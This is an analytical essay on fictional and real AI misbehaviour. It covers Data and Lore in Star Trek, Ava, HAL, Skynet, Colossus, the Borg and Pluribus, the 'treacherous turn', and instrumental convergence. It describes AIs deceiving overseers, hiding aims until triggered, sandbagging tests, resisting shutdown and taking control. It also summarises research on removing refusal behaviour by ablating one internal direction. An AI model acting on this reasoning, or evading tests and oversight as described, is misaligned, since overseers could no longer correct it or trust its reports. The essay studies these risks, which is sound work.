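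The writers wanted an easier way to tell Data from his brother Lore, so they decided during filming that Data could not use contractions such as "I'm". But he uses one in the closing scene, after Lore has gone, so a viewer who relied on that sign would conclude that the crew had thrown the wrong android off the ship.

Ava's deception in *Ex Machina* lasts longer and is more successful. Nathan, the founder of a technology company, has built her and keeps her locked up. He invites Caleb, one of his programmers, to spend a week judging whether she has a mind. Ava causes power cuts that switch off Nathan's cameras, and during them she tells Caleb not to trust Nathan. Caleb notices that she behaves differently when she thinks nobody else is watching. He takes this as a sign that she is being honest with him, but it could equally be a sign that she adjusts what she says to her audience.

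In *Ex Machina*, Nathan and Caleb both know that Ava wants to escape. Nathan tells Caleb that the real test was whether she could use a human to do it. Caleb doesn't realize how little his own fate matters to her plan, and she leaves him locked in the house. The film doesn't settle whether she ever felt anything for him.

### A command that Data doesn't know about

In "Brothers" (October 1990), the *Enterprise* is rushing a sick child to hospital when Data stops talking mid-sentence. Reactor's *Brothers* (2012) describes him walking to the bridge without responding to anyone. He changes the ship's course and cuts off the air supply to the bridge, which forces everyone else to leave. In the account in Lynch's *Brothers*, Picard then orders the ship to split in two, and Data cancels the order in Picard's voice. Data locks the controls with a code about forty characters long, walks past the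 security teams, shielded by a series of force fields, and beams down to a planet.

Soong, whom everyone had thought dead, is waiting for him there. He had built a recall command into Data and has now used it. When Soong restores Data's independence, Data doesn't remember how he arrived.

If anyone had asked Data the day before whether he had aims his captain didn't know about, he would have said no and meant it. Watching his face or checking his statements for consistency would not have helped. Someone who could read his program might have found the command. The ship's designers could also have limited the damage, without knowing what anyone aboard wanted, by preventing one officer who could imitate voices from taking over the whole ship.

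Soong believes that Lore is still in pieces, so he doesn't expect the signal that summons Data to bring Lore too. Lore switches Data off and swaps clothes with him. Soong, who built both androids, mistakes Lore for Data and gives Lore the emotion chip meant for Data.

### Values that someone else changed

"Descent", a two-part story from 1993, starts with Data killing a Borg in anger during a fight. According to Memory Alpha's *Descent*, he tells La Forge and the ship's counsellor, Deanna Troi, about his rage, and he is most worried that he felt pleasure afterwards. Troi assures him that anger is natural, but the pleasure worries her too. His crewmates nevertheless let him question a captured Borg, who works at a device on his own arm while Data's emotions rise. Data frees him and they escape together. The crew don't notice the device, although Doux Reviews found the episode's attention to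 it heavy-handed.

Lore is behind all this. His stray Borg lost their sense of purpose after a drone named Hugh brought individuality back among them. La Forge works out that Lore is transmitting only negative emotions to Data. According to TrekCore, he also suspects that Lore has dismantled Data's ethical program. Data tells his friends that trying to become human was a mistake and that he is no longer their puppet. He prepares to replace parts of La Forge's brain in an experiment that kills 60% of its subjects.

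His friends build a device that restarts the ethical program, which takes effect gradually. Data first puts off the procedure with an excuse that Memory Alpha describes as false. For a short time he hides from Lore his own aim of sparing La Forge. Lore suspects that something has gone wrong and tests him by ordering him to kill Picard. Data answers that killing him would be wrong.

*Evil Doctor, Ethical Android*, by Grech, Scerri and Zammit, examines the ethical subroutines that Lore switched off. In *Star Trek*, these are the parts of a machine's program that determine what it treats as right and wrong. Grech and colleagues interpret them as a conscience that someone can remove. They also discuss the two-part *Voyager* story "Equinox" (1999), in which the crew of another ship delete the holographic Doctor's ethical subroutines so that he will extract information from a captive, whatever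 the harm to her. Once he has them back, he remarks that anyone can "flick a switch" and turn him into Mister Hyde. Grech and colleagues conclude that designers should install such safeguards before powerful machines arrive, though they worry about who might tamper with them.

They also write that Lore took away Data's ability to follow Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, and Inverse likewise describes Data as bound by those laws. The laws forbid a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm, and require it to obey humans unless that would cause harm and to protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two laws. But Data refused to submit to Maddox's experiment in "The Measure of a Man", and a robot bound by the laws would have had to agree. The confusion may come from Data's "positronic" brain, a word the show's writers borrowed from Asimov.

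A more serious objection to the idea of a removable conscience is that values are unlikely to sit in one part that can be switched off. The plot of "Descent" supports this objection better than its dialogue does. Disabling Data's ethics does not by itself give him a reason to help Lore, so Lore also has to supply anger and resentment. To hurt La Forge, Data also needs his ordinary knowledge of what the operation will do to a brain, and a good doctor could refuse to operate because of that same knowledge.

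*Voyager* is no more consistent about this. In "Latent Image" (1999) the Doctor has time to save only one of two patients with equal chances of survival, and he picks his friend. He can't stop going over the choice, and his captain explains that his ethical and cognitive subroutines have formed a loop. In "Darkling" (1997) he tries to improve himself by adding traits from historical figures such as Socrates and Byron, and he develops a cruel second personality. His decency seems to depend on how all his traits work together. Grech and colleagues also cite the machine ethicists Wallach and Allen, who doubt that anyone can reduce ethics to a consistent set of laws. If they are right, a programmer would have trouble writing a complete ethical subroutine.

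Evidence from real language models points both ways. The models that grew malicious after learning to write insecure code suggest that changing one habit can change a model's whole character. But *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes something close to a switch. In each of the 13 open chat models studied, a single pattern of internal activity governed whether the model refused harmful requests, and erasing it largely stopped the refusals. Refusing is one behaviour and hardly amounts to a conscience, but anyone who relied on refusals for safety would understand the Doctor's complaint about the switch.

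### The hard case of "The Most Toys"

In "The Most Toys" (May 1990), a trader named Kivas Fajo fakes Data's death in a shuttle explosion and adds him to a collection of rare objects. Fajo asks whether Data has ever killed anyone. According to Memory Alpha's *The Most Toys*, he has not, and he has a strong inhibition against harming living things. His program does allow him to use deadly force in defence, an exception that Asimov's First Law does not contain.

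Data tries to escape with Varria, Fajo's assistant. Fajo kills her with a disruptor, a weapon that causes a slow, painful death, and threatens to kill others unless Data goes back to his display chair. Data picks up a second disruptor. Fajo taunts him, saying that an android who can't feel rage can't fire. Data says, "I cannot permit this to continue," and aims. At that instant the *Enterprise* beams him away. The transporter chief finds the weapon discharging and shuts it down. When Riker mentions this, Data replies, "Perhaps something occurred during transport, Commander."

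Most viewers think Data fired. Looper's *5 Worst Things Data Ever Did On Star Trek, Ranked* argues that he meant to kill Fajo and then lied, which would make him as capable of lying as Lore. (Looper says the transporter chief, O'Brien, raises the matter with Data, but it is Riker.) The critic at Jammer's Reviews also thinks Data meant to shoot, but can't see why he would lie about it. Even Memory Alpha's article on the weapon states as fact that he fired.

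Shari Goodhartz, who wrote the episode, meant Data to have fired, and Brent Spiner was adamant that he had. The producers wanted it left ambiguous, and it is ambiguous on screen. Data's words and aimed weapon make it very likely that he intended to kill Fajo. But he could still have been threatening Fajo when the transporter took hold, or have pulled the trigger for some purpose short of killing him. His reply to Riker doesn't settle the question, because it is literally true that something occurred during transport. The reply has the same form as his answer about La Forge's examination in "Clues", where he was hiding a great deal.

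If Data did mean to kill, he hardly hid it. He had told Fajo that he could use deadly force in defence, and he announced that he would not let the killing go on. Fajo didn't believe him because he assumed that Data, who felt no rage, could have no reason to shoot. If Data had a hidden aim, it lay behind his answer to Riker. He may have wanted to avoid an inquiry or protect his reputation, or he may have been unsure how to describe what he had done. Riker relied on him and didn't find out which. Even when an act is defensible, the account of it can give people a reason to worry, because they will have to depend on such accounts next time.

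### "It has behaved well so far"

Data's crewmates trust him because of his record. People reason about machines in this way all the time, and about each other. Written out in full, the argument needs more premises than it seems to:

1. The machine has behaved well on every occasion its users know about.
2. It was not behaving well merely because that served some other purpose.
3. Nobody has given it orders that outrank its users' interests.
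4. It contains no aim that is still waiting for a trigger.
5. Nobody will change its aims.
6. So its aims are good, and its users can go on relying on it.

A record of good conduct directly supports only the first premise. The third premise fails for Ash, who could be a competent science officer until the company's interests conflicted with the crew's. It also fails for HAL and for Data in "Clues". Data's case weakens the first premise too, because the crew's knowledge of him is missing a day. The second premise fails for Ava, who is charming because she needs Caleb, and for Lore, who is helpful because he needs the shields down. The fourth fails in "Brothers" and the fifth in "Descent". In both stories the crew had judged Data's own values correctly, and he still endangered them.

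A good record also makes changes visible. In "The Most Toys", La Forge can't accept that Data died through pilot error. He goes through the recordings and finds that Data failed to send a trivial status message a few seconds before the explosion. Data had never skipped a procedure before, so La Forge concludes that something had gone wrong with him. The same method would help against an impostor like Lore or a gradual change like the one in "Descent". It would not expose a machine that had been pretending from its first day, because its ordinary behaviour would be the pretence.

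### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called that last possibility a "treacherous turn". An AI with aims its makers would reject cooperates while it is weak, then acts on those aims once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it. The AI understands that its makers will switch it off or alter it if they discover its aims. Good behaviour keeps it running and persuades them to give it more freedom. Behaving well therefore serves the AI's aims, whatever they are, until its makers can no longer interfere.

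Lore and Ava do roughly this, but because scriptwriters made Lore spiteful and Ava a prisoner. Bostrom's version doesn't require spite, and would apply even to a machine that wanted to calculate digits of pi, if it could see that its makers stood in the way.

His argument also explains why more testing may not help. Suppose a well-meaning machine passes a test of its conduct 99 times in 100, and a careless machine with bad aims passes half the time. Ten passes in a row multiply the odds in favour of the well-meaning machine by (0.99/0.5)¹⁰, or about 926. But a machine with bad aims that understands the tests will also pass 99 times in 100, so no number of passes changes the odds between it and the well-meaning machine.

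Writers have to reveal a machine's hidden aims to the audience, so their stories contain clues like the device on the Borg's arm. Bostrom imagines a machine clever enough to leave none. He also describes how experience could mislead developers. If smarter systems caused fewer accidents for years, people would reasonably conclude that smarter means safer, until they built one smart enough to hide its aims and wait. A machine might also hide its abilities by failing tests on purpose. Data does something similar in "The Most Toys" when Fajo shows him off to a rival collector and Data stands so still that the visitor takes him for a mannequin.

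One form of the treacherous turn involves no deceit. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, the only way to do that is to be useful and pleasant. Once it can put electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, it does so. The AI never changed or concealed its goal. Its makers hadn't foreseen what the goal would lead to when the AI had more options, and a less capable version of the AI might not have foreseen it either.

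The deceitful form requires a machine to have aims that reach beyond the present task, know that people are testing it, and pretend convincingly with little practice. Less capable systems would presumably try first and do it badly, as Lore does when he fails to recognise the order "make it so", which would give their makers some warning. Researchers now look for such early failures in real models, including in staged tests where a model can resort to blackmail. The warning helps only if developers address the cause. If they just retrain a model until the bad behaviour disappears from the tests, they may have removed the bad aim or taught the model which behaviour to hide.

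## Assimilation as a goal and as a method

The Borg announce what they are going to do to people and then do it, because they are usually too strong to depend on anyone's trust. Their final goal is perfection, and in *First Contact* the Queen explains that they added their synthetic parts in pursuit of it. The series never makes clear how they would know they had achieved it. In practice, perfection means possessing whatever is valuable in other species, so any new species may have something the Borg still lack.

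Assimilation serves this goal in five steps. The Borg select a target, capture it, convert its body, link its mind to the Collective and use what it knows. The two-part 1990 story "The Best of Both Worlds" shows all five steps, with Captain Picard as the target.

### How the Borg take Picard

The *Enterprise* is searching for whoever destroyed a colony of nine hundred people and left a crater in its place. A Borg cube intercepts the ship, and the Borg address Picard by name and order him to come aboard. This puzzles his officers, who thought the Borg cared only about technology. In dialogue quoted in Memory Alpha's *The Best of Both Worlds*, the Borg later explain to Picard that human cultures are "authority-driven" and that a human voice will make it easier to introduce themselves. Picard commands the strongest ship in the fleet, so they expect people to listen to him, and they want him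 for that position at least as much as for his mind.

The *Enterprise* breaks away and hides in a dust cloud. The cube waits outside and drives the ship out with explosive charges. Drones appear on the bridge, and one seizes Picard and vanishes with him. Picard tells his captors that his culture is based on freedom and self-determination, and they reply that both are irrelevant. When he says that humans would rather die, they tell him that death is irrelevant too. They aren't trying to convince him, because they can assimilate him without his agreement.

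A rescue party finds Picard's uniform in a drawer, then finds Picard with machinery fitted to his face and body. Drones later attach a mechanical arm and drain the colour from his skin, while a single tear runs down his cheek. Picard now calls himself Locutus of Borg. Data discovers that Locutus and the cube constantly exchange signals, and these signals hold the Collective together. In later stories conversion is much quicker. A drone injects microscopic machines called nanoprobes through tubes in its hand, and surgery comes afterwards.

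The *Enterprise* fires its best new weapon at the cube and does no damage. Locutus explains that Picard's knowledge and experience now belong to the Borg, and he addresses Riker as "Number One", Picard's name for him. Starfleet gathers forty ships at the star Wolf 359, and the cube wrecks the fleet within minutes. It is hard to judge how much Picard's knowledge contributed, because the cube had already withstood the *Enterprise*'s ordinary weapons before the Borg captured him.

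Riker wins because the Borg know only what Picard knew when they took him, not what Riker would think of next. Picard had heard a plan to split the *Enterprise* in two and would have considered the half with fewer weapons unimportant. Riker splits the ship, and the Borg ignore that half, as he hoped. It then provides cover for a shuttle, from which Data and Worf board the cube and carry Locutus off.

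Data connects himself to Locutus, and Picard manages to get the word "sleep" through. Data can't reach the cube's weapons, so he uses the less protected command that makes drones rest. The Borg fall dormant, and the cube destroys itself.

Picard's goals had evidently survived. Before the battle, an officer suggested that the Borg had Picard's help, and Admiral Hanson angrily denied that Picard would ever assist them. Both were right in a way, since the Borg were using Picard's knowledge against his own goals. An assimilated person therefore loses their goals in the sense that the goals stop guiding what the person does, though the Borg may not have erased them.

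### A motive that kept changing

In 1989 the Borg wanted only technology, but by 1990 they also wanted people, and Locutus gives a reason for the change. He tells Worf that the Borg only wish to raise the quality of life for all species, and he can't understand why anyone resists. Worf answers that he likes his species the way it is. According to Memory Alpha, Michael Piller, who wrote the story, hoped that villains who believed in a greater good would be more credible and more chilling.

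A later episode makes Locutus's reason hard to accept. In "Mortal Coil" (1997), Seven of Nine, a former drone aboard *Voyager*, says that the Borg met a people called the Kazon and judged them unworthy of assimilation because they would have detracted from the Borg's perfection. If the Borg wanted to raise the quality of life for everyone, a backward people would be among the first they helped. The refusal suggests that the Borg choose targets by how much each would add to the Collective, and that any benefit to the assimilated is a by-product.

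The Queen brought a personal will to assimilation. In *First Contact*, Picard remembers that she wanted him to give himself to her freely as well as be assimilated. The Borg voices that told him self-determination was irrelevant would have had no use for his consent. In the *Voyager* story "Unimatrix Zero" (2000), drones with a rare gene meet as their former selves in a shared dream and forget it on waking. The Queen regards this as a disease and destroys several of her own ships because a handful of drones aboard might be affected. This seems to serve her control more than the pursuit of perfection.

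*Star Trek: Picard*, a sequel series, took the Borg in two opposite directions. In its 2022 season, a Queen from an altered timeline takes over the body of a scientist, Agnes Jurati. Jurati argues from inside that the Borg will always lose in the end because they hold their Collective together by fear and domination. She persuades the Queen, and they leave to build a collective that people join by choice. Centuries later, the new collective asks to join the Federation, the alliance that Starfleet serves. The Queen is still drawn to perfection but no longer pursues it by force.

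The 2023 season returns to the original Borg, whom *Voyager*'s crew had nearly wiped out with a disease. This Queen has gone mad with loneliness and has consumed her own drones to stay alive. She now wants to multiply her own kind and annihilate everyone else, rather than perfect the Borg by adding other species to them. She still uses assimilation, but only as a weapon. Her allies alter Starfleet's transporters to secretly add Borg genes to everyone who uses them. A single signal then turns the younger officers into drones, and she orders them to kill the rest.

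### What survives of the victim's goals

Assimilation is one of several ways a strong group can deal with a weaker one. These ways differ most clearly in what happens to the weaker group's goals.

| Way of dealing with others | What happens to their goals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extermination | The goals end with the people who had them | The Queen's order in 2023 to kill everyone who isn't Borg |
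| Conquest | People keep their goals but can't freely pursue them | An occupied country that still wants independence |
| Trade | Both sides keep their goals and get something towards them | *Voyager*'s crew offer the Borg a weapon against a shared enemy in return for safe passage |
| Persuasion | Some goals change, for reasons the person can examine and reject | Jurati talks the Queen out of ruling by force |
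| Voluntary merger | Members agree on common goals and give up some of their own | The collective that Jurati and the Queen build |
| Assimilation | The goals stop guiding the victim, whose abilities now serve someone else's | Picard as Locutus |

In everyday speech, immigrants assimilate when they take up the language and habits of a new country. They may still want what they wanted before, such as a decent job or a good school for their children. The Borg's version goes much further because it also changes what people want. The table also shows that the Borg of "Q Who" were doing something else when they cut out a piece of the *Enterprise*'s hull with eighteen people inside. They were after the ship, and nothing in the episode suggests that they had any use for the people's minds.

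Hugh, the drone in "I, Borg" (1992), is a harder case. The *Enterprise* crew rescue him from a crash and cut him off from the Collective. He calls himself Third of Five until La Forge gives him a name. If Hugh became a drone in infancy, like the babies in the nursery in "Q Who", he had no earlier goals to lose, but the Borg took away his chance to form any. He soon begins to form them on the ship. When Picard tests him by posing as Locutus and ordering him to help assimilate the crew, Hugh refuses because La Forge is his friend.

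The crew had earlier planned to plant an unsolvable geometric puzzle in Hugh's mind and send him home, so that it would spread through the Collective and disable it. They would have used him against his own people without his knowledge, much as the Borg had used Picard. Picard drops the plan and offers Hugh asylum. Hugh would like to stay, but the Borg would come looking for him, so he chooses to return to protect the crew, a concern the Collective doesn't share.

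In *First Contact*, Data has locked the ship's main computer, and the Queen needs the code. She relies mostly on sensation and argument rather than assimilation, though her approach looks like assimilation. Christine Wertheim's chapter on the film, *The Hybrid, the Whore and the Machine* (2002), follows the encounter scene by scene. The Queen grafts living skin onto Data's arm and blows on it, and he feels it. They argue about perfection, and she maintains that a mixture of organism and machine is better than either alone. He breaks free, but a drone slashes the new skin and the pain stops him. The Queen then kisses him. Wertheim thinks his confusion before the kiss, when his programs no longer determine what he does, is his first really human experience.

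By the end of the film, Data appears to have joined the Borg Queen. She orders him to destroy the first human ship to travel faster than light, but he misses on purpose and then releases a coolant that eats away her flesh. He later admits to Picard that her offer tempted him for 0.68 seconds, which he considers a very long time for an android.

The Queen appealed to a goal that Data already had. If he had accepted, he would have kept his wish to be more human, and even come closer to fulfilling it, but lost his loyalty to his crew. Her offer was therefore a bribe, a kind of trade. It also shows why someone who can use force might prefer to tempt. Drones could take Data's body apart, but the Queen wanted something that was easier to get with his help.

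### Can assimilation harm someone who is happy with it?

Picard suffered, and he was glad to be rescued. Many drones seem content, and some former drones want to go back. The argument that the Borg have harmed even the contented ones goes roughly like this:

1. The person had goals of their own and was able to reconsider them.
2. Replacing someone's goals without their agreement harms them, even if it causes no suffering.
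3. Assimilation replaces a person's goals with the Collective's, without their agreement.
4. The drone's contentment comes from the same procedure, so it can't show that the procedure was good for the person.
5. So assimilation harms the person, however content the drone may be.

The first premise is false of anyone who became a drone as a baby, but the argument can be repaired by counting the loss of goals they would have formed. The second premise is more open to dispute, and anyone who believes that a life goes well only to the extent that it feels good will reject it. Danaher and Petersen's *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* questions the related assumption that losing one's individuality must be bad. They argue that a society of joined minds could be desirable and allow a form of flourishing. But they are writing about humans who use technology to join themselves together, so their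 argument would not excuse the Borg.

One objection to the fourth premise is that people often approve afterwards of things done to them against their will. A delirious patient may fight off a nurse and thank her the next day, and if the patient's thanks count, a drone's approval should count too. But approval is good evidence only if the person could have withheld it. The nurse's treatment restores the patient's own judgment, which the patient could still use to complain. A drone can't withhold approval, because the Borg instil it as part of assimilation.

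Seven of Nine is an awkward case for this reply. The Borg assimilated her as a child, and *Voyager*'s crew cut her off from the Collective when she was an adult. In "The Gift" (1997) she demands to go back. Captain Janeway refuses, arguing that Seven lost the ability to make a rational choice when the Borg took her. Seven complains that Janeway is denying her the freedom humans claim to value. She later prefers life on the ship, but by then Janeway has been shaping her for years. If the drone's approval is suspect because the Borg produced it, Seven's preference for the ship may be suspect because Janeway helped produce it.

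Seven's later judgment is still better evidence than a drone's, because she constantly argues with Janeway, disobeys her and remembers both lives well enough to compare them, while a drone can do none of this. But her judgment doesn't prove that Janeway was entitled to decide for her at the start.

Another objection is that the original person no longer exists, so nobody is left to be harmed or to consent. Picard seems to believe something like this in *First Contact*, where he orders his crew to shoot any colleague the Borg have assimilated and says this would be a favour to the victim. His own recovery from assimilation is the best argument against that order. It may also be unclear who remains after assimilation. In *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023) examine a mind spread over many bodies, modelled on one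 in Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*, and conclude that it is neither definitely one person nor definitely many. If the Collective is like that, "the victim" may not refer to a definite person while the link lasts. Picard and Seven can still be wronged by the loss of what they had before the link and by what they remember after it.

### The friendly group mind of *Pluribus*

The Borg are cruel, so viewers can easily oppose them without deciding what is wrong with assimilation. *Pluribus*, a television series by Vince Gilligan that began in November 2025, removes most of the cruelty. Scientists pick up a coded message from space that leads to a virus, which joins almost all of humanity into one mind. Only thirteen people are immune, including Carol Sturka, a novelist in Albuquerque who wants to undo the joining. The joined people, known as the Others, smile at her and bring her whatever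 she asks for.

In The Hastings Center's *The Benign Zombies of Pluribus*, the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno contrasts the Others of *Pluribus* with the Borg. The Others hate to cause harm and have ended war, violence, racism and sexism. They have also ended personal uniqueness, and Moreno asks whether the gains justify that loss. According to the Civitas Institute, the Others cannot lie, refuse even to pick an apple, and will convert Carol only if she agrees.

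The Others nevertheless fit the definition of assimilation. The virus joined people without their consent and killed millions in the process. The Others are kind, but they still intend to include everyone. Everyone who has been joined now works for a purpose that came with the virus, and they are building an enormous transmitter to send it to other planets.

The Others also find ways around their own rules. Connolly's *On Pluribus, You're Going To Miss Carol When She's Gone* describes how they left Carol alone for forty days after she tried to reverse the Joining, their name for the merger, and came back when she was desperate for company. Zosia, the woman through whom they usually speak to Carol, flatters her, admits to distracting her from her research and then sleeps with her. Carol eventually learns that the Others are making stem cells from eggs she had frozen years earlier, so that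 they can convert her. They had promised not to force her, and they kept that promise only in the narrow sense that nobody had to touch her.

The case that matters most for the argument comes in the final episode of the first season, when Kusimayu, a young immune woman in Peru, agrees to join. Connolly calls her the first person on Earth to consent. Her joined relatives sing with her in Quechua as the virus takes hold. They stop singing before her body reaches the ground, and afterwards they pack up and leave the village, leaving the animals they had raised to fend for themselves. They had performed the customs for Kusimayu's benefit and had no reason to continue once she joined.

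Kusimayu agreed to be one with her family, but the family she knew was partly an act, so her consent wasn't properly informed. If the Others had told her everything and she had still said yes, the third premise would be false, and the argument would not show that joining harmed her. She still couldn't change her mind, though. Because nobody could trust her approval afterwards, her consent would have to be judged almost entirely by how well she understood the choice beforehand.

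Viewers disagree about whether the joined are happy. Preston (2025) thinks they seem happy, but adds that this could be "just the virus talking" and that we may never know. Žižek (2026), in *Pluribus*, doubts it. He points to the sports hall where they sleep in rows, and to their hunger. They won't kill anything to eat, so their food includes a drink made partly from people who have died naturally. He suspects that they greet Carol so warmly because she is one of the few minds left that isn't their own. The first season doesn't confirm this interpretation. But the harm argument doesn't require the Others to be secretly miserable, since it was meant for the case in which they aren't.

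### What critics think the Borg are about

The most obvious reading of the Borg is as an expression of fear of technology. In the master's thesis *Resistance is Futile*, Lafond (2020) argues that they express a mistrust of technology at every scale, from the networked society down to the cells of each drone. The Borg violate the body first and then silence the mind. Lafond also finds that they reflect American attitudes of their time, and that their uniformity stands for Soviet socialism.

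That second finding fits another reading, in which the Borg express a fear of collectivism. Wertheim calls them a blend of "insect-virus-commie-machine" and the reverse of Margaret Thatcher's view that there are only individuals and no society. She thinks the fear rests on a false choice, because in every culture people become individuals through their relations with others. In *Drones, Clones and Alpha Babes*, Relke (2006) points to an essay on the Borg and American anti-collectivism by the political scientists Patrick Jackson and Daniel Nexon, who believe *Star Trek* can offer insight into American foreign policy that studying the policy directly would not.

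The history of the Borg suggests that the idea began with collectivism, since Hurley's original insects had a group mind and the machinery came later. *Pluribus* also supports the collectivist reading, because many viewers find its Others frightening even though they have no implants. The technological reading better explains why the Borg look as they do and why people now connect them with AI.

Wertheim goes further and defends the Borg. In her view, the Collective doesn't make everyone the same, because each member shares in the differences of all the others. She thinks the crew of the *Enterprise* is the truly conformist group. She is right that the Borg preserve a great variety of knowledge and abilities, but they don't preserve a variety of aims. The *Enterprise* crew can quarrel over whether to turn Hugh into a weapon, so their aims vary more than those of the whole Collective.

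Critics who concentrate on gender write mainly about the Queen. Wertheim argues that *First Contact* makes being human inseparable from being sexual, since Data comes closest to humanity in the arms of a woman. She also notes that this woman is an old-fashioned type who uses men's needs to get what she wants. In one of her book's two long essays, Relke examines the gendering of the Borg and reads *Star Trek* as a challenge to the family values of the American Christian right. This approach explains a good deal about the Borg after 1996, but less about "The Best of Both Worlds", where the Collective speaks in many voices and needs a captain to speak for it.

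Critics have proposed a similar range of meanings for *Pluribus*. Žižek lists an AI takeover, alien control, totalitarian communism and consumer society, and thinks the series does not settle on one. In Sojourners' *‘Pluribus’ Turns Happiness Into a Virus, and Peace Into a Problem*, Gilligan says he likes to let viewers decide what the series is about.

### Do AI companies assimilate human writing?

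Some people now compare AI training to the Borg. *The Borg And AI*, an opinion essay from Wrongspeak Publishing, argues that developers assimilated human knowledge by feeding the whole internet to their models. According to the essay, people had no choice, because anything they put online became available to the new collective. It describes this as exactly like the Borg.

The comparison is good in some respects. Developers have trained models on a vast amount of writing without asking the people who wrote it. They also filter out text they consider poor, much as the Borg passed over the Kazon. What they take can then be used against the people it came from. An illustrator or translator who competes with a model trained partly on their own work is in something like Starfleet's position at Wolf 359. One reader of the essay objected that a model that has read everything hasn't learned everything,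 but to compete with a translator it only has to learn enough to do the job.

"Exactly" is wrong, however, partly because the essay's list includes private email, most of which never went into a training set. Starfleet also lost Picard when the Borg took him, whereas a novelist whose book is copied by a developer still has the book and every goal she had before. The text never had goals to lose. Nor does training link writers to one another or to the model, as signals linked Locutus to the cube. Copying someone's work without permission may be unfair or unlawful, but by the test in the table it is much closer to taking property than to assimilation.

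The metaphor also wrongly casts the model as the Borg, when people at a company decide what to collect and do it for the company's purposes. Writers can resist a company, as they did when they sued Anthropic for downloading pirated copies of their books. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

*Pluribus* may be a closer match for what worries people about using AI. Rowles (2025) finds it plausible that the series is a comment on AI, which Gilligan has openly criticised, and asks what would distinguish people if everyone knew the same things. The Others have all of humanity's knowledge, yet RealClearBooks' *In Pluribus, Groupthink Spells the End of Art* (2025) observes that they are keen on science and logistics but have no working artists. The worry here is that people will grow alike, which could happen even if every writer had been asked for permission and paid.

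The Wrongspeak essay claims that anyone who lets AI write an email is giving in to the collective. But usually that person is using a tool to do something they already wanted to do, so their goals don't change. It would be different if a company built a chatbot that gradually changed its users' goals to suit the company, while keeping them pleased with the result. Its influence would require no implants and would resemble Zosia's courtship of Carol far more than the capture of Picard.

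## Why fictional machines seek power over humans

The Borg capture people because people have something the Borg can use. Other fictional machines seize power because they resent their servitude, fear the off switch, want to keep humans safe or look down on them. Resentment and contempt need a mind that works somewhat like ours. But a machine with no feelings could still have a goal that humans obstruct, and researchers on AI risk worry mostly about that motive.

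### Revolt and pride

The robots in Čapek's *R.U.R.* do the world's work and later fight its wars. One of them, Radius, refuses to keep working. He tells Helena, the factory manager's wife, that he wants no master and would like to be master over people. The robots rise up and kill every human except a builder named Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

Dr Gall, one of the factory's scientists, confesses that he changed the temperament of some robots at Helena's request. She had hoped that robots with something like a human soul would understand people and hate them less. If Gall's explanation is right, the robots rebelled because he had made them more human. Another manager points out that Gall altered only a few hundred, and instead blames the number of robots in the world.

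A machine would need a fairly complex psychology to resent servitude. A dishwasher, for example, would have to want to do something else with its time and blame its owner for the arrangement.

Lore acts out of pride when he deceives the *Enterprise* crew to get his way. He thinks androids are better than living beings and that he is better than Data. In "Brothers" he is still bitter that Soong built Data instead of repairing Lore. Being superior doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to rule, but Lore also cares about rank and takes slights to heart, as many humans do.

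### Fear of the off switch

HAL gives two explanations for its conduct. When it refuses to let Bowman back into the ship, it says the mission is too important to let him endanger it. Later, as Bowman shuts down its higher functions, it tells him it is afraid. A machine that felt nothing could not be afraid, but it could still have the same reason to protect the mission.

Skynet's motive is vaguer. In *The Terminator*, a soldier from the future says only that the network came to see all people as a threat. *Terminator 2* (1991) adds that Skynet's operators panicked when it became self-aware, and they tried to switch it off. Skynet then fired its missiles at Russia, knowing the Russian counterattack would destroy its enemies at home.

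Peter Watts, a science fiction novelist, doubts this story in *Pursuant to Last Post’s Comment Thread about Machine Suffering…*. He writes that human fears and desires come from brain structures that evolved over millions of years, and he is sceptical that an AI without them would feel threatened. Skynet would not need fear to resist a shutdown if it had unfinished work that the shutdown would interrupt, but its only stated goals in the first two films are its own survival and the end of humanity.

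In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) separates malevolent machines from indifferent ones. He calls Skynet malevolent because it sends robots to hunt people down, and considers HAL and Ava more rational. He adds that nearly all serious writers on the dangers of advanced AI reject the idea of a robot uprising and worry about indifferent machines instead.

### Control without malice

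Some fictional machines take over for humanity's benefit. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles to prevent war. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two begin to exchange information. When the governments cut the connection, each computer launches a missile, and one of them destroys a Soviet town. Technicians later try to disarm the missiles in secret. In a broadcast to the world, Colossus declares that its makers built it to prevent war and that it has succeeded. During the speech, it detonates two of the missiles in their silos to show that it won't tolerate interference.

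Isaac Asimov had imagined a gentler version in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). Four Machines manage the world economy under a version of his First Law, which forbids them to harm people. The world's leader notices small errors, such as a steel surplus and a canal behind schedule, and suspects that opponents of the Machines are disobeying the Machines' instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines already allow for the disobedience and are making the errors on purpose to ease their opponents out of influential jobs.

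Calvin explains that the Machines now apply the law to humanity as a whole. Humanity would suffer if it lost them, so they must protect themselves first. Asimov's Machines value their own survival only because it helps them protect humanity. They don't fear death or bear anyone ill will. Researchers would set out much the same reasoning about self-preservation more formally half a century later.

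The Borg also need no malice, at least before the Queen appears, because they see people as material for perfecting themselves. This motive only makes sense if people are a good source of what the machine wants. In *The Matrix*, machines farm humans for electricity, which Eden calls highly unlikely, since a human body yields very little and takes a lot to keep alive. A real machine that wanted electricity would do better with a power station, though it might still take the land that people live on. In the published version of his chapter on global catastrophes (2008), Yudkowsky wrote more generally that an AI need neither love nor hate you to have another use for your atoms.

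### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. He argued that unless its designers take precautions, the robot will resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and gather resources without regard for other people's safety, because these actions would help it win more games.

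Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) named the idea and listed five such means: staying in operation, keeping one's present final goal, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources. Keeping the same goal is the least obvious. If someone reprograms the chess robot to enjoy losing, it will win fewer games, so the change would be bad by its current standards.

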